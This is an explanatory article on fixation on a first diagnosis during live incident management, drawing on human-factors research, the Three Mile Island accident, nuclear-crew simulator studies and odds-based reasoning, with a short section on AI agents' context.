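# Fixation on a First Diagnosis During Live Fault Management, in People and in AI Agents

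## What fixation is and how it is recognized during an incident

Fixation means keeping a diagnosis or course of action despite available evidence that should have prompted its revision. The term is used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, procedures and one another. Researchers in that field have described fixation in anesthesiologists and in reactor crews, including the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979, who believed an open valve was shut. Language models now diagnose computer outages and repair software, which raises the question of whether they too will keep an early explanation after evidence contradicts it.

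### Acting on an unfinished diagnosis

Someone managing a live fault has to diagnose it while the plant, patient or website goes on running (or failing), unlike someone repairing a radio on a workbench, who can take as long as the diagnosis needs. *How the cockpit manages anomalies* (Carim, Saurin and Dekker) traces a standard account of this work, the dynamic fault management model, to the researcher David Woods. According to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), people rarely have complete information when an incident begins. They form a provisional assessment from partial data, act on it, and use what happens next to correct it, so they diagnose and act at the same time.

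Incident response also has a different aim from debugging, according to Hochstein (2026), an engineer who responds to software outages, in *Dear researchers*. A debugger looks for the source of the problem and a permanent repair, whereas an incident responder wants the system healthy again as soon as possible. The responder will undo a recent change merely because it coincided with the trouble, which is much weaker evidence than a debugger would accept.

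In an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026, engineers stopped the crashes two days before they found the cause. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) is an account by one of the engineers who handled it. After an alert on a Saturday, Calabro first suspected the external network links, but monitoring showed no problem there. A burst of errors in the logs showed that the servers were running out of ports, the numbered endpoints that a computer needs for new connections. The engineers saw this almost at once, but not what was using up the ports. The errors came from every part of the cache, the fast store that shields the main database, so they did not point to a single source. On Monday the service fell into a loop of crashes and restarts, and about half the users had intermittent trouble for about eight hours. The team broke the loop that day by spreading connections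 over many local addresses, which multiplied the supply of ports. They did not find and fix the cause until Wednesday, when they traced the problem to a new internal service that sometimes asked for 15,000 to 20,000 posts in a single request.

A stopgap of this kind also changes the evidence. Once ports are plentiful, port exhaustion is no longer a useful clue, even if no one has found the service responsible. Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* gives a simpler case from a factory control room, where an alarm signals that a pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. An operator who stops the pump saves it and clears the alarm, but still does not know which of these caused the overheating.

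It is often right to treat the symptoms before finding the cause. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which an infusion device let a blood-pressure drug run freely into the patient. The physicians ruled out the device because they had switched it off, but this cut only the power and left the tube open. They did not find the cause until the bag was nearly empty. Meanwhile, they gave drugs that raised the patient's blood pressure, which was the correct treatment for the unidentified condition, and the patient was not harmed.

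Waiting can also be right. Seventy-nine minutes after the explosion aboard Apollo 13, flight director Lunney was still questioning his controllers before letting them shut the valve to a fuel cell, which would be hard to reverse. He later called this "stalling." Woods and colleagues use the episode to illustrate a tradeoff, with no general solution, between acting early on little information and waiting for more data while the situation gets worse.

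### The definition and its two criteria

Fixation occurs when people hold on to an inappropriate judgment or action "in the face of opportunities to revise." They miss new evidence, discount it or explain it away. A wrong first guess is therefore not a sign of fixation. In the cases Woods and colleagues have in mind, the first assessment tends to be reasonable because it fits the partial evidence of the early minutes. In garden-path problems, strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer.

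Fixation therefore has two criteria. The first is persistence over time. Woods and colleagues require only "some form" of it and set no number of minutes, which is sensible because how long is too long differs between a cardiac arrest and a slow website. The second is that people had opportunities to revise their diagnosis during the incident, through cues that could have started a revision if people had noticed them and interpreted them properly. These cues may be "potentially available," so they include facts that nobody saw but that a check would have revealed. This leaves room for disagreement about which checks it was fair to expect of busy people.

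An airliner incident from 1991, which Woods and colleagues retell from an unpublished report, shows why the second criterion matters. During the climb, the crew received 54 warning messages, many of them conflicting, and suspected trouble in an engine that was working normally. The aircraft had a serious fire in the wing and engine mounting. The pilots learned of it from air traffic control after touchdown, because no cockpit display had indicated a fire. Their wrong diagnosis persisted, but it is hard to call that fixation when the decisive cue was missing from the instruments.

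Medical writing often uses the word more loosely. *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), applies it to people who focus on one aspect of a situation while ignoring more relevant information, and *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) defines it in much the same way. Neither definition mentions time. France's health authority, the Haute Autorité de Santé (2023), describes "tunnel vision", in which a person concentrates so hard on a goal that they entirely miss warning signs. This description usefully conveys that fixated people do not realize they are fixated, though they may look stubborn to others. But it leaves out people who see a warning sign and find a reason to dismiss it.

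### Three patterns

Véronique De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of fixated behavior in 1990. In an invented outage that can illustrate all three, an online shop's checkout begins to fail ten minutes after the engineers release new code. The real cause is a full disk on the database server.

In "this and nothing else," people stick to one explanation or strategy and repeat it. The shop's engineers withdraw the new code, but the errors continue. They withdraw the previous version too, then go through the release log a third time, while disk alerts pile up on a screen nobody opens. This pattern is the easiest to spot because people keep repeating steps that don't work. They often notice the lack of results but carry on.

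"Everything but that" looks like the opposite, because the engineers consider many hypotheses. They restart the web servers, suspect the payment provider, block some unusual traffic and call the network team. They never consider the database, which is the actual cause, because they moved it to new hardware last month and regard it as sound.

In "everything is O.K." fixation, people do not respond to the change at all. For example, the engineer on duty sees the error rate climb, recalls that the monitoring software misreported errors last week, and silences the alert. When customers complain, the engineer blames old versions of the phone app.

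### What fixation is not

Anchoring and premature closure can lead to fixation or resemble it. Anchoring is the pull of an early value, cue or hypothesis on later judgment, and it comes in degrees. An engineer who gives the new code too much weight but drops the idea when a rollback doesn't fix the problem was anchored but not fixated. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before doing enough to test it or its alternatives. It can happen before any contrary evidence exists, for instance if the engineers declare the incident over at the first quiet minute. If the errors come back and the engineers still insist on their explanation, premature closure has become fixation.

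Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. It is one way a fixation can persist, but Woods and colleagues list others. People may fail to shift their attention as the incident unfolds, or be unable to think of another hypothesis that would explain what they see. They may also prefer a single cause that explains everything to two simultaneous faults, which is usually sensible but can occasionally be disastrous.

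Cognitive lockup is harder to separate from fixation, because Woods and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. It is more useful to keep them apart and use cognitive lockup for handling faults one at a time. Stanton reports that in Moray and Rotenberg's (1989) process-control experiments, participants who were dealing with one fault would not act on another, possibly more urgent one. Their diagnosis of the first fault could still be entirely correct.

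Engineers can also misdiagnose a fault because they lack the relevant knowledge. An engineer who has never learned that the checkout depends on that database cannot use a disk alert, however visible it is. Woods and colleagues use the second criterion to separate fixation from such inexperience, though the boundary is not sharp because people also fail to recall things they know. At least in medicine, it is unclear how much each contributes to errors. Norman and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on diagnostic error and found that experimenters can induce cognitive biases, but that nobody has firmly established how far these cause real errors. Teaching doctors to recognize biases did not reduce errors, while reorganizing their knowledge brought small, consistent gains.

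### The opposite failure

Changing your mind sooner is not enough to avoid trouble, because the opposite of fixation is also a danger. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner called this opposite failure thematic vagabonding, in which a person jumps from one hypothesis or issue to the next without testing any of them properly. At the online shop, an engineer might begin a rollback, abandon it halfway to look at a network graph, and leave the graph when a customer complaint comes in.

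From outside, that engineer looks much like the team showing "everything but that." But the fixated team keeps excluding the same explanation each time it changes direction, while the vagabond doesn't consistently pursue or exclude any explanation. An observer usually can't tell the two apart from people's actions alone and has to know why they left the database out. Later work on simulated anesthesia emergencies counts fixation and vagabonding among four modes of problem-solving.

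Woods and colleagues see a conflict behind fixation between revising as the situation changes and keeping a coherent picture of it, which people lose if they chase every signal. In 1994 they called the way practitioners manage this conflict "largely unstudied." Changing hypotheses often is not in itself a bad sign. In *Approaching Overload*, Grayson (2019) followed engineers' hypotheses through the chat logs of four web outages, marking which ones stayed tentative and which ones people acted on. The responders had gaps in their understanding of their own systems and filled them as they went. However, chat logs contain only the ideas people chose to share, so they omit any hypothesis that someone considered and dropped without mentioning it.

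### Judging with the answer in hand

Nearly every judgment of fixation comes from someone who already knows the true cause. People who know how an event ended rate that ending as more probable than people who don't, even when told to answer as if they did not know it. This effect, called hindsight bias, is tested with a design that Baruch Fischhoff introduced in 1975, in which experimenters describe an event to all participants, tell some of them how it ended, and ask everyone how likely each possible ending was. Outcome bias is a related effect on how people judge the quality of decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had anesthesiologists rate identical care with either a bad or a neutral result attached, and they consistently judged it substandard when the result was bad.

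In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and pick the cognitive biases at work in each from a list. Half the cases had endings that implied a correct diagnosis, and the physicians found an average of 1.75 biases in each of these. They found an average of 3.45 in the other cases, whose endings implied a wrong diagnosis. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement between 0.000 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis, so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, which probably lowered agreement, but live incidents are ambiguous too. If a single reviewer concludes after a bad outcome that responders fixated, that is therefore weak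 evidence that they did.

Responders are also right to ignore some signals that don't fit their diagnosis. Hochstein points out that a large software system produces some errors even when it is working normally, so an error that appears during an incident may be unrelated. During the Bluesky outage, Calabro saw substantial packet loss between a cloud provider and the company's data center and posted a notice attributing the outage to a third party. The packet loss was real but had not caused the outage.

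Hindsight can make a cue seem like stronger evidence than it was at the time. Suppose that the shop's engineers, before trying a rollback, reasonably think the new code is nine times as likely as the database to be at fault. Then a disk alert comes in. Such alerts are common, so the chance of seeing one is 0.3 even if the code is to blame, compared with 0.9 if the database's disk is. The alert is disconfirming evidence, meaning an observation that is less likely if the leading diagnosis (the explanation people are currently acting on) is true than if a rival is. It cuts the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, so the code is still the more likely cause. A second independent cue of equal strength would make the odds even, and a third would put the database ahead. An investigator who knows the disk was at fault will be tempted to date the fixation from the first alert, when the engineers still had good reason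 to favor the code.

According to Woods and colleagues, the most successful remedy for hindsight bias is to have investigators explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened. Warning them about the bias or telling them to disregard the outcome does little. Woods and colleagues also want anyone who calls an assessment erroneous to state the standard they used. For fixation, that means naming the cue, when it was available, and what a competent person could have concluded from it at that moment.

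### The same question for an AI agent

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a log search or a test program, reads the result and chooses the next step. Its context is the text it can read when it produces its next output, which, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, includes the model's own response. Earlier turns normally stay in the context in full, and Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* notes that tool results and the model's own reasoning accumulate over a long run. A diagnosis that an agent writes down at its second step is therefore still among its inputs at the fortieth, along with the evidence against it. The main exception is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary that the model writes. An early conclusion may survive in that summary after the observations behind it have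 gone. Researchers call the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run its trajectory. This record makes the second criterion easier to apply to agents than to people, because anyone can look up which tool results the agent had received before a given step. How much a particular result should have counted is still a matter of judgment, and a reader who knows the right answer is as prone to hindsight bias here as elsewhere.

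## Three Mile Island: a valve believed shut

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began in the Unit 2 reactor just after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979. A relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the operators believed it was shut. They also believed the reactor had too much water, when it was running short, so they cut back the emergency supply. The second belief did more harm, since the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency water on.

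### The parts that matter

In a reactor of this kind, hot water under high pressure carries heat from the core to two steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's own water from boiling. The tank holds water with steam above it, and electric heaters can raise the pressure by making more steam. The operators used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole system held, because they had no gauge for the level in the reactor itself.

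The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer and lets off steam when the pressure gets too high. The steam goes down a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Operators can close a block valve between the pressurizer and the relief valve if the relief valve sticks open. If pressure in the system drops too far, high pressure injection starts automatically, and two large pumps force in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

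The pressurizer's water level and pressure usually rise and fall together, but they can move in opposite directions when there is a hole at the top of the pressurizer. As steam and water escape, the pressure drops until water in the reactor starts to boil. The steam bubbles push the remaining water into the pressurizer, so the level gauge can read full while the reactor is emptying.

### The first ten minutes

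The pumps that fed the steam generators stopped at 4:00:37, according to the timeline in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Investigation into Information Flow during the Accident at TMI* (1981). The reactor's water could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded, and three to six seconds later the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, the point at which the relief valve opens. At eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, though radioactive decay in the core went on producing heat. All of this was normal. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stayed open.

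A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, as it would have been on almost any other day.

The pressurizer level dipped at first, but after 48 seconds it began to rise because the crew had started a pump that was adding more water than the open valve let out. Meanwhile, the steam generators were boiling dry. Emergency pumps had started to feed them, but a valve on each of the two lines was closed. Two panel lights showed this, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. With nothing to cool it, the reactor's water expanded again and pushed the pressurizer level higher.

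Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and high pressure injection came on. The water level in the pressurizer kept climbing. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he had thought "we were soon going to have a solid system." A system is solid when water fills all of it, including the pressurizer, leaving no steam cushion and making the pressure hard to control.

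At five and a half minutes the water in the reactor began to boil, which pushed the level up further, and the operators responded by draining water. Over the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through the stuck valve and this drain. Full injection could have supplied more than three times the average loss of 320 gallons a minute, but the throttled pump could supply less than a third of it.

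The crew found one of the real faults quickly. Eight minutes in, someone noticed that the steam generators were getting no water, and the other control room operator, Craig Faust, opened the two closed valves. The lapse had no significant effect on the accident's outcome, but it gave the crew one more thing to puzzle over.

### Two hours of contrary evidence

At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment building. At 4:15 the drain tank, which had been filling from the open valve, burst its safety disc and spilled onto the floor. By 4:20 the neutron count in the core was higher than normal, a sign that steam was displacing water there, but nobody in the control room recognized it. The building's temperature and pressure were also rising, and the operators turned on its coolers and fans.

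Around this time a caller from the building next door told Frederick that the sump held more than six feet of water, and the control room computer confirmed it. Frederick did not know where the water had come from. It might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the building, and by 4:39 they were off. The precaution was sensible, but the crew had not traced the water to a leak.

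More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust said afterwards. According to the President's Commission, the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind events and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Alarms were poor evidence even in normal operation. A shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 of them lit.

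The temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve was a more direct clue. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F meant that the valve was open. Under another, the operators were supposed to close the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because one of the valves leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later found readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. The pipe was routinely well above the 130°F limit, so exceeding it was no longer much of a warning.

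Zewe recalled that readings on the morning of the accident were around 230°F, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F. He put the heat down to the relief valve having opened earlier, since the pipe would take a while to cool. That explanation was reasonable at 4:10 but became less so the longer the pipe stayed hot.

Shortly after 5:00 the four pumps that circulated the reactor's water began to shake violently, because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and piping. Following their training, they stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

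The crew knew that something did not make sense. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, had arrived at about 4:45 and found the pressurizer level off the top of its scale while the pressure was low. He had never seen one high and the other low. The operators on shift later said that they had not seen this combination in the plant or in a training simulator either.

### Why cutting back the water seemed right

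Frederick's decision made sense for someone who did not know that the reactor was losing water. His instructors had taught him to hold the pressurizer at a set level and never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, but they had not prepared him for a leak that makes the level rise.

The regulator, the NRC, had not paid much attention to such leaks either. The President's Commission found that it had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 federal safety study had calculated that small breaks were much more likely and could end just as badly. A large break drains the pressurizer, so anyone trained mainly on large breaks would expect its level to fall. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

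Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection, apparently because of the rising level. No serious harm followed, because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised similar concerns. Operators at other plants received no instructions based on the incident or these warnings before March 1979.

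The earlier event at Davis-Besse is the best evidence that the trouble did not lie with the four particular operators at Three Mile Island. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, describes the event in his later article, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. It began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did. Derivan is hardly a neutral judge, but few people were better placed to know how the readings looked from the control panel.

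### Who closed the block valve

The valve was closed at 6:22. The fullest account of how that happened comes from Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor due to take over Unit 1 that morning. He described it to investigators seven weeks later in the NRC's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979).

Someone phoned Mehler at home at about 5:00, as was usual after a reactor shutdown, and he reached the control room at about 5:45. He saw a full pressurizer and a pressure of roughly 900 pounds per square inch, which was low but fairly steady. He reasoned that at that pressure there must be steam in the hot legs, the large pipes that carry water out of the reactor. He thought the pressure was not recovering because either a valve was open or the pressurizer's heaters were not working.

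It was reasonable to suspect the heaters, because their circuit breakers had a history of tripping. A colleague, Carl Guthrie, checked and reported that all the breakers were closed. Mehler also called up the temperatures of the pipes below the relief valve and the two safety valves beside it. The safety valves' pipes were within a couple of degrees of each other, but the relief valve's pipe was about 26 degrees hotter. Before the accident, he was used to differences of two to five degrees. He concluded that the relief valve was "weeping," or leaking slightly, and told the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, to close the block valve. Scheimann closed it, and the pressure began to rise.

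Mehler underestimated the leak, but this didn't matter because closing the block valve stops a leak of any size. The crew told him afterwards that they had already checked the same temperatures and seen no difference between the pipes. Mehler guessed that steam from the relief valve had warmed all three pipes, since they drain into a common line. If he was right, the crew's check was reasonable but the result misled them.

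Other people gave different accounts. Leland Rogers, Babcock & Wilcox's site representative, said that he asked during a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether the block valve was shut, that Kunder sent someone to check, and that the answer came back that it was. Frederick testified once that the crew closed the valve because a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, and another time that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Investigators in 1979 did not settle the question. Mehler's account seems the most likely, because it specifies who did what and agrees with Frederick's first version. It is also consistent with Frederick's second version, since a crew that has run out of ideas is likely to accept a suggestion from someone else.

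Mehler succeeded without having more information than the operators already there. He told the NRC that he had not looked at the injection flow, did not know that the drain tank had burst, and had not seen the sump readings, which were on a panel behind the consoles. He had also missed the first hour and three-quarters, so he had not watched the level climb, decided what to do about it at 4:05, or explained away a hot pipe. His fresh view of the problem may have helped him. Later research on fixation finds that a fresh view does help, and the NRC tried to build one into control-room staffing after the accident.

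There are reasons for caution, though. Mehler may simply have known something useful, since he had heard that steam had formed in the hot legs once before, on another shift. He was also not the only newcomer. Kunder had arrived at about 4:45 and had noticed the contradiction between level and pressure, yet the valve stayed open for another hour and a half. Michael Ross, who supervised operations at Unit 1, was already standing near the pressurizer controls when Mehler walked in.

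### Did the crew fixate?

People began to argue over blame almost at once. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six potential "human, design and mechanical failures" behind it. The President's Commission criticized the operators for improper decisions and for not heeding other signs that the valve was open, but it also blamed their training, their procedures, the control room and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. Woods and colleagues say the accident did much to make "human error" a familiar label. They regard attributing an error to someone as a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one.

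Bad instruments and bad training can explain what the crew did in the first ten minutes without any need to assume fixation. The crew believed the valve was shut because of the indicator light, and they cut back the injection of cooling water because they feared the pressurizer would fill completely. A hot pipe did not alarm them because they already knew about a slight leak. The crew at Davis-Besse also cut back injection, which suggests the cause was not peculiar to the people at Three Mile Island.

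This explanation is weaker for the two hours that followed. Operators at Davis-Besse closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, though low power may have made that event easier to handle. Mehler's case is a closer comparison. He saw the same panel light, which still indicated a closed valve, and his training was similar. The President's Commission's *Deposition of Metropolitan Edison Company by Brian A. Mehler* (1979) records that he came from a coal-fired power station and then took the company's own reactor courses, plus two weeks at Babcock & Wilcox. He had the valve closed a little over half an hour after he arrived.

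Calling this fixation requires a cue, a time, and a conclusion that a competent person could have drawn from the cue. The sump water is the best candidate for the cue, because Frederick knew about it by 4:39 at the latest and had checked it on the computer. Six feet of water in a building that was heating up, while the reactor's pressure stayed low, suggested a leak somewhere inside. Closing the block valve would have quickly tested whether the relief valve was the source, though the evidence did not single it out. The NRC's interviewer told Mehler that he was a little surprised nobody had closed the block valve sooner, and asked whether it had given trouble in the past. Mehler could not remember any incident. The crew can therefore fairly be called fixated from about 4:40 until 6:22, although someone who gives more weight to the confusion in the room could reasonably choose a later starting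 time.

The crew's fixation was closest to the "everything but that" pattern. They cooled the building, stopped the sump pumps, shut down the circulating pumps, and kept looking for causes. Zewe concluded from a radiation alarm that a tube had ruptured in one of the steam generators, and he told Mehler that they had just isolated that generator because of it. By 5:45, the crew no longer thought the whole system was intact, but they had checked the relief valve, decided it was shut, and turned to other possible causes.

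Closing the block valve did not correct the other mistake. By 6:15 the water in the reactor had dropped below the top of the core, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered. Mehler and his colleagues planned to enter the containment building and vent the steam from the hot legs, but radiation alarms at about 6:45 made that impossible. Nobody turned high pressure injection back on until about 7:20, and then it ran for only 18 minutes. The panel light cannot explain this delay, since the valve was shut by then. Perhaps the rising pressure misled the operators into thinking the problem was solved, so they did not ask how much water had already been lost.

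## Problems whose early evidence points to the wrong cause

The operators at Three Mile Island saw a panel light suggesting that a valve was closed. A hot pipe and a flooded sump gave them reason to doubt this, but only much later. In a garden-path problem like this one, the misleading cues come first and are usually stronger than the cues for the right answer.

The metaphor is familiar from linguistics, where Lewis (1992) gives Bever's (1970) classic example: "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and then can't fit "fell" into the sentence. The sentence is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Readers who can't find this meaning wrongly conclude that the sentence is faulty. People who misdiagnose a fault can make the same mistake by deciding that a gauge must be wrong.

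### Why experts take the wrong path

A few specific symptoms remind experienced diagnosticians of a small part of what they know, and they work within that part. This is efficient, but it fails when two quite different faults produce similar symptoms. The diagnostician then thinks of the wrong fault and may never consider the right one. Expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' knowledge, make the same errors when they use this strategy, so the errors don't require stubbornness, fatigue or fear.

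*Strolling Down the Garden Path* (Johnson and Thompson, 1981) uses the phrase "garden path" for tasks on which experts are prone to err. Johnson's group in Minnesota also studied medical diagnosis. *LCS*, a chapter based on Paul Feltovich's dissertation, presents the group's view that expertise consists of knowledge and reasoning adapted to a task environment. If so, an expert's habits should fit common cases best, and the most dangerous case is a rare one that looks common at first.

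### A leak in an unexpected place

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis tested nuclear crews on faults of this kind in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). They filmed 22 crews, 11 at each of two plants, on the plants' training simulators. Half were regular shift crews, and half were made up of administrative staff who kept up their operating licenses. Each plant ran its own versions of two emergencies, which gave 38 usable runs.

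The study followed a much smaller one from 1992, in which Roth, Woods and Pople gave the same leak to human crews and to a computer simulation of operators' reasoning. *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987) describes an earlier stage of work on that program. According to Roth and colleagues, the people and the program reached the leak using the same evidence and line of reasoning. The program detected disturbances sooner and traced their implications more thoroughly, while the people did most of their diagnosing when their written procedures left them time. This suggests that the people were limited more by attention than by logic. The evidence is thin, though, because only one crew of two training instructors faced each version of the leak.

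In the first of the 1994 emergencies, high-pressure water from the reactor leaked past closed valves into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure cooling circuit. A relief valve on that circuit opened and sent the water to a drain tank inside the containment building, which burst the tank. The early alarms showed falling pressure and water level in the pressurizer, then radiation in the containment building, so the event looked like an ordinary leak inside containment. Part of the low-pressure circuit broke only later, letting water escape elsewhere. The researchers timed the symptoms so that crews who followed their procedures would reach the instructions for a leak inside containment. In 19 of the 20 runs, the procedures had no route from those instructions to the ones for the actual leak.

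At the first plant, an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure circuit sounded among many others, seconds before the reactor shut down. Six of the 11 crews missed it. The five crews that noticed it all then checked the circuit's gauges, and four of them recognized the problem early. Four of the six crews that missed it recognized the problem only after an instructor, playing an operator in the next building, phoned with a strong hint or the answer.

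By the end, eight of the 11 crews had a single explanation that covered all the symptoms. Two others believed they had two separate leaks, one inside containment and one outside. Neither mentioned the burst tank, which linked the two sets of symptoms. They had probably missed it, so their mistake looks more like a lack of evidence than a refusal to revise their diagnosis. The last crew knew only that something was wrong with the low-pressure circuit.

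Crew J, one of the eight, had missed the alarm and never got the phone call. About half an hour after the shutdown, its members gathered around the plant drawings to work out what could be feeding the drain tank. They set aside the low-pressure circuit because the valves leading to it were shut and had no power, and they suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps instead. One of them pointed out that closing the seal line would show within seconds whether they were right. They closed it, and the reactor's pressure kept falling.

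The operator in charge then asked why they had ruled out the low-pressure circuit. A colleague replied that he had only thought it less likely. They looked at the alarm printout and found the alarm they had missed. The pressure in the circuit had since returned to normal because a pipe had burst, so the printout was the only record of the symptom left in the control room. About 40 minutes after the shutdown, one of them suggested that water was flowing backward through leaking check valves, which are meant to let it flow only one way.

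The researchers had originally intended the water to come through a different pair of valves, but the training instructors thought the check valves were at least as plausible, so the researchers accepted either answer. The evidence did not clearly point to one valve, even for people who had designed the fault.

Five crews at this plant began with a rather implausible explanation, and three of them later found a better one. In all three, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the original. Roth and colleagues take this as suggestive support for the view that newcomers correct a wrong diagnosis more easily than its author does. The support is very weak, because if all five members of a crew are equally likely to find the better explanation, someone other than the original proposer will find it four times in five. That would happen in all three crews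 about half the time by chance.

At the second plant, the researchers suppressed the alarm on the low-pressure circuit. Five of the nine crews still realized early on that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing water so fast that pressure and humidity in the containment building should have been rising, and they were not. Seven crews found the problem in the low-pressure circuit by asking what could be flowing into the drain tank. Another found it by luck, when an operator stopped a pump for a different reason and noticed that a pressure reading did not fall, as he had expected it to.

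Crews could also create misleading evidence themselves. In this version, the leak spread into a separate cooling-water system, and crews following that system's procedure switched a shared loop of pipework from one half of the system to the other. The switch set off radiation alarms in the second half, and some crews wrongly concluded that the loop was leaking. One crew had already blamed a cooler in the low-pressure circuit, which was the wrong component in the right system. In response to the alarms, it blamed the loop instead, which was further from the truth.

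### A leak that looks like cooling

The second emergency combined two faults. The steam generators lost their water supply, and while working to restore it, the crews briefly opened the pressurizer's relief valve. The valve then failed to close fully, although its indicator showed it as closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The crews' efforts to restore the water supply were also cooling the reactor. Cooling shrinks the reactor's water, which lowers the level and pressure in the pressurizer. At first, a leaking valve also lowers both.

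At the first plant, five of eight crews identified the leak. Later, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure kept falling, and the drain tank began to fill. Cooling could not explain these signs. An operator in Crew M called out that the level was "screaming" upward. Within a minute the crew was discussing a steam leak from the pressurizer, and about four minutes later it closed the block valve. The pressure in the drain tank then stopped rising.

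Crew E noticed all the same symptoms but never connected them. Its members watched the tank burst and asked where the water had come from. Four minutes later the operator in charge wondered aloud about a relief valve "some place," but nobody followed this up. He later decided to concentrate on the steam generators because he thought the reactor still had adequate cooling. This hardly counts as fixation on a diagnosis, since the crew openly admitted that it couldn't explain what it was seeing. Crew H is a better example because it blamed the rising level on a drain line that was out of service, which might explain the level but not the steam bubble forming in the reactor.

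The runs at the second plant are the most useful for judging persistence, because closing the block valve there stopped the leak. Three of the ten crews closed it routinely when they closed the relief valve, so they never had a leak. Five closed it because they suspected a leak, and two left it open. All ten crews saw the pressurizer's level and pressure fall, whether or not they had a leak.

Seven crews considered starting emergency injection because of the falling readings, and all seven decided against it. Six had no leak and correctly attributed the readings to cooling. The seventh reasoned the same way but was wrong. A little later, seven crews reached a written step that called for injection at low pressure. All seven declined, and five were right and two were wrong.

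A rule that makes people revise a diagnosis sooner will also make some of them abandon a correct one. One of the two crews with a leak eventually corrected its mistake by following a written limit. Its technical adviser noticed that the reactor's water was too close to boiling, and the crew started injection. Another crew had no leak, but cooling alone had taken its pressurizer level below a similar limit of 4 percent. It started injection unnecessarily and risked losing the water supply it had just restored.

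About 10 percent of crews had serious trouble finding the fault, including at least one crew in each of the four versions. The researchers designed the emergencies to be difficult, so this rate is weak evidence of how often crews go wrong in real ones. Crews that misdiagnosed the fault but kept following the procedures would eventually have taken steps that prevented severe core damage, although conditions would have become much worse first.

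### When revision is due

The odds calculation used earlier for the online shop's disk alert can also distinguish justified persistence from fixation. Suppose that, based on past incidents, cause A starts out four times as likely as cause B. An early cue is five times as likely under A as under B, which raises the odds to 20 to 1 in favor of A. Four later cues are each three times as likely under B as under A, so each multiplies B's side of the odds by three. The last column of the table shows the result when someone treats each later cue as only 1.5 times as likely under B.

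| Evidence so far | Odds of A to B, later cues at full weight | Odds of A to B, later cues discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents only | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Early cue | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| One later cue | 20 to 3 | 13 to 1 |
| Two later cues | 20 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Three later cues | 20 to 27 | 6 to 1 |
| Four later cues | 20 to 81 | 4 to 1 |

Someone who still favors A after two contrary cues is right to do so, even if B turns out to be the cause. They should switch to B after the third, when it becomes slightly more likely. A person who discounts the cues still favors A by about 4 to 1 after all four, although the evidence now favors B by about 4 to 1. That person would need eight such cues to change their mind. People who discount cues this way can still notice every one and become a little less sure of A each time, and they may well think of themselves as open-minded.

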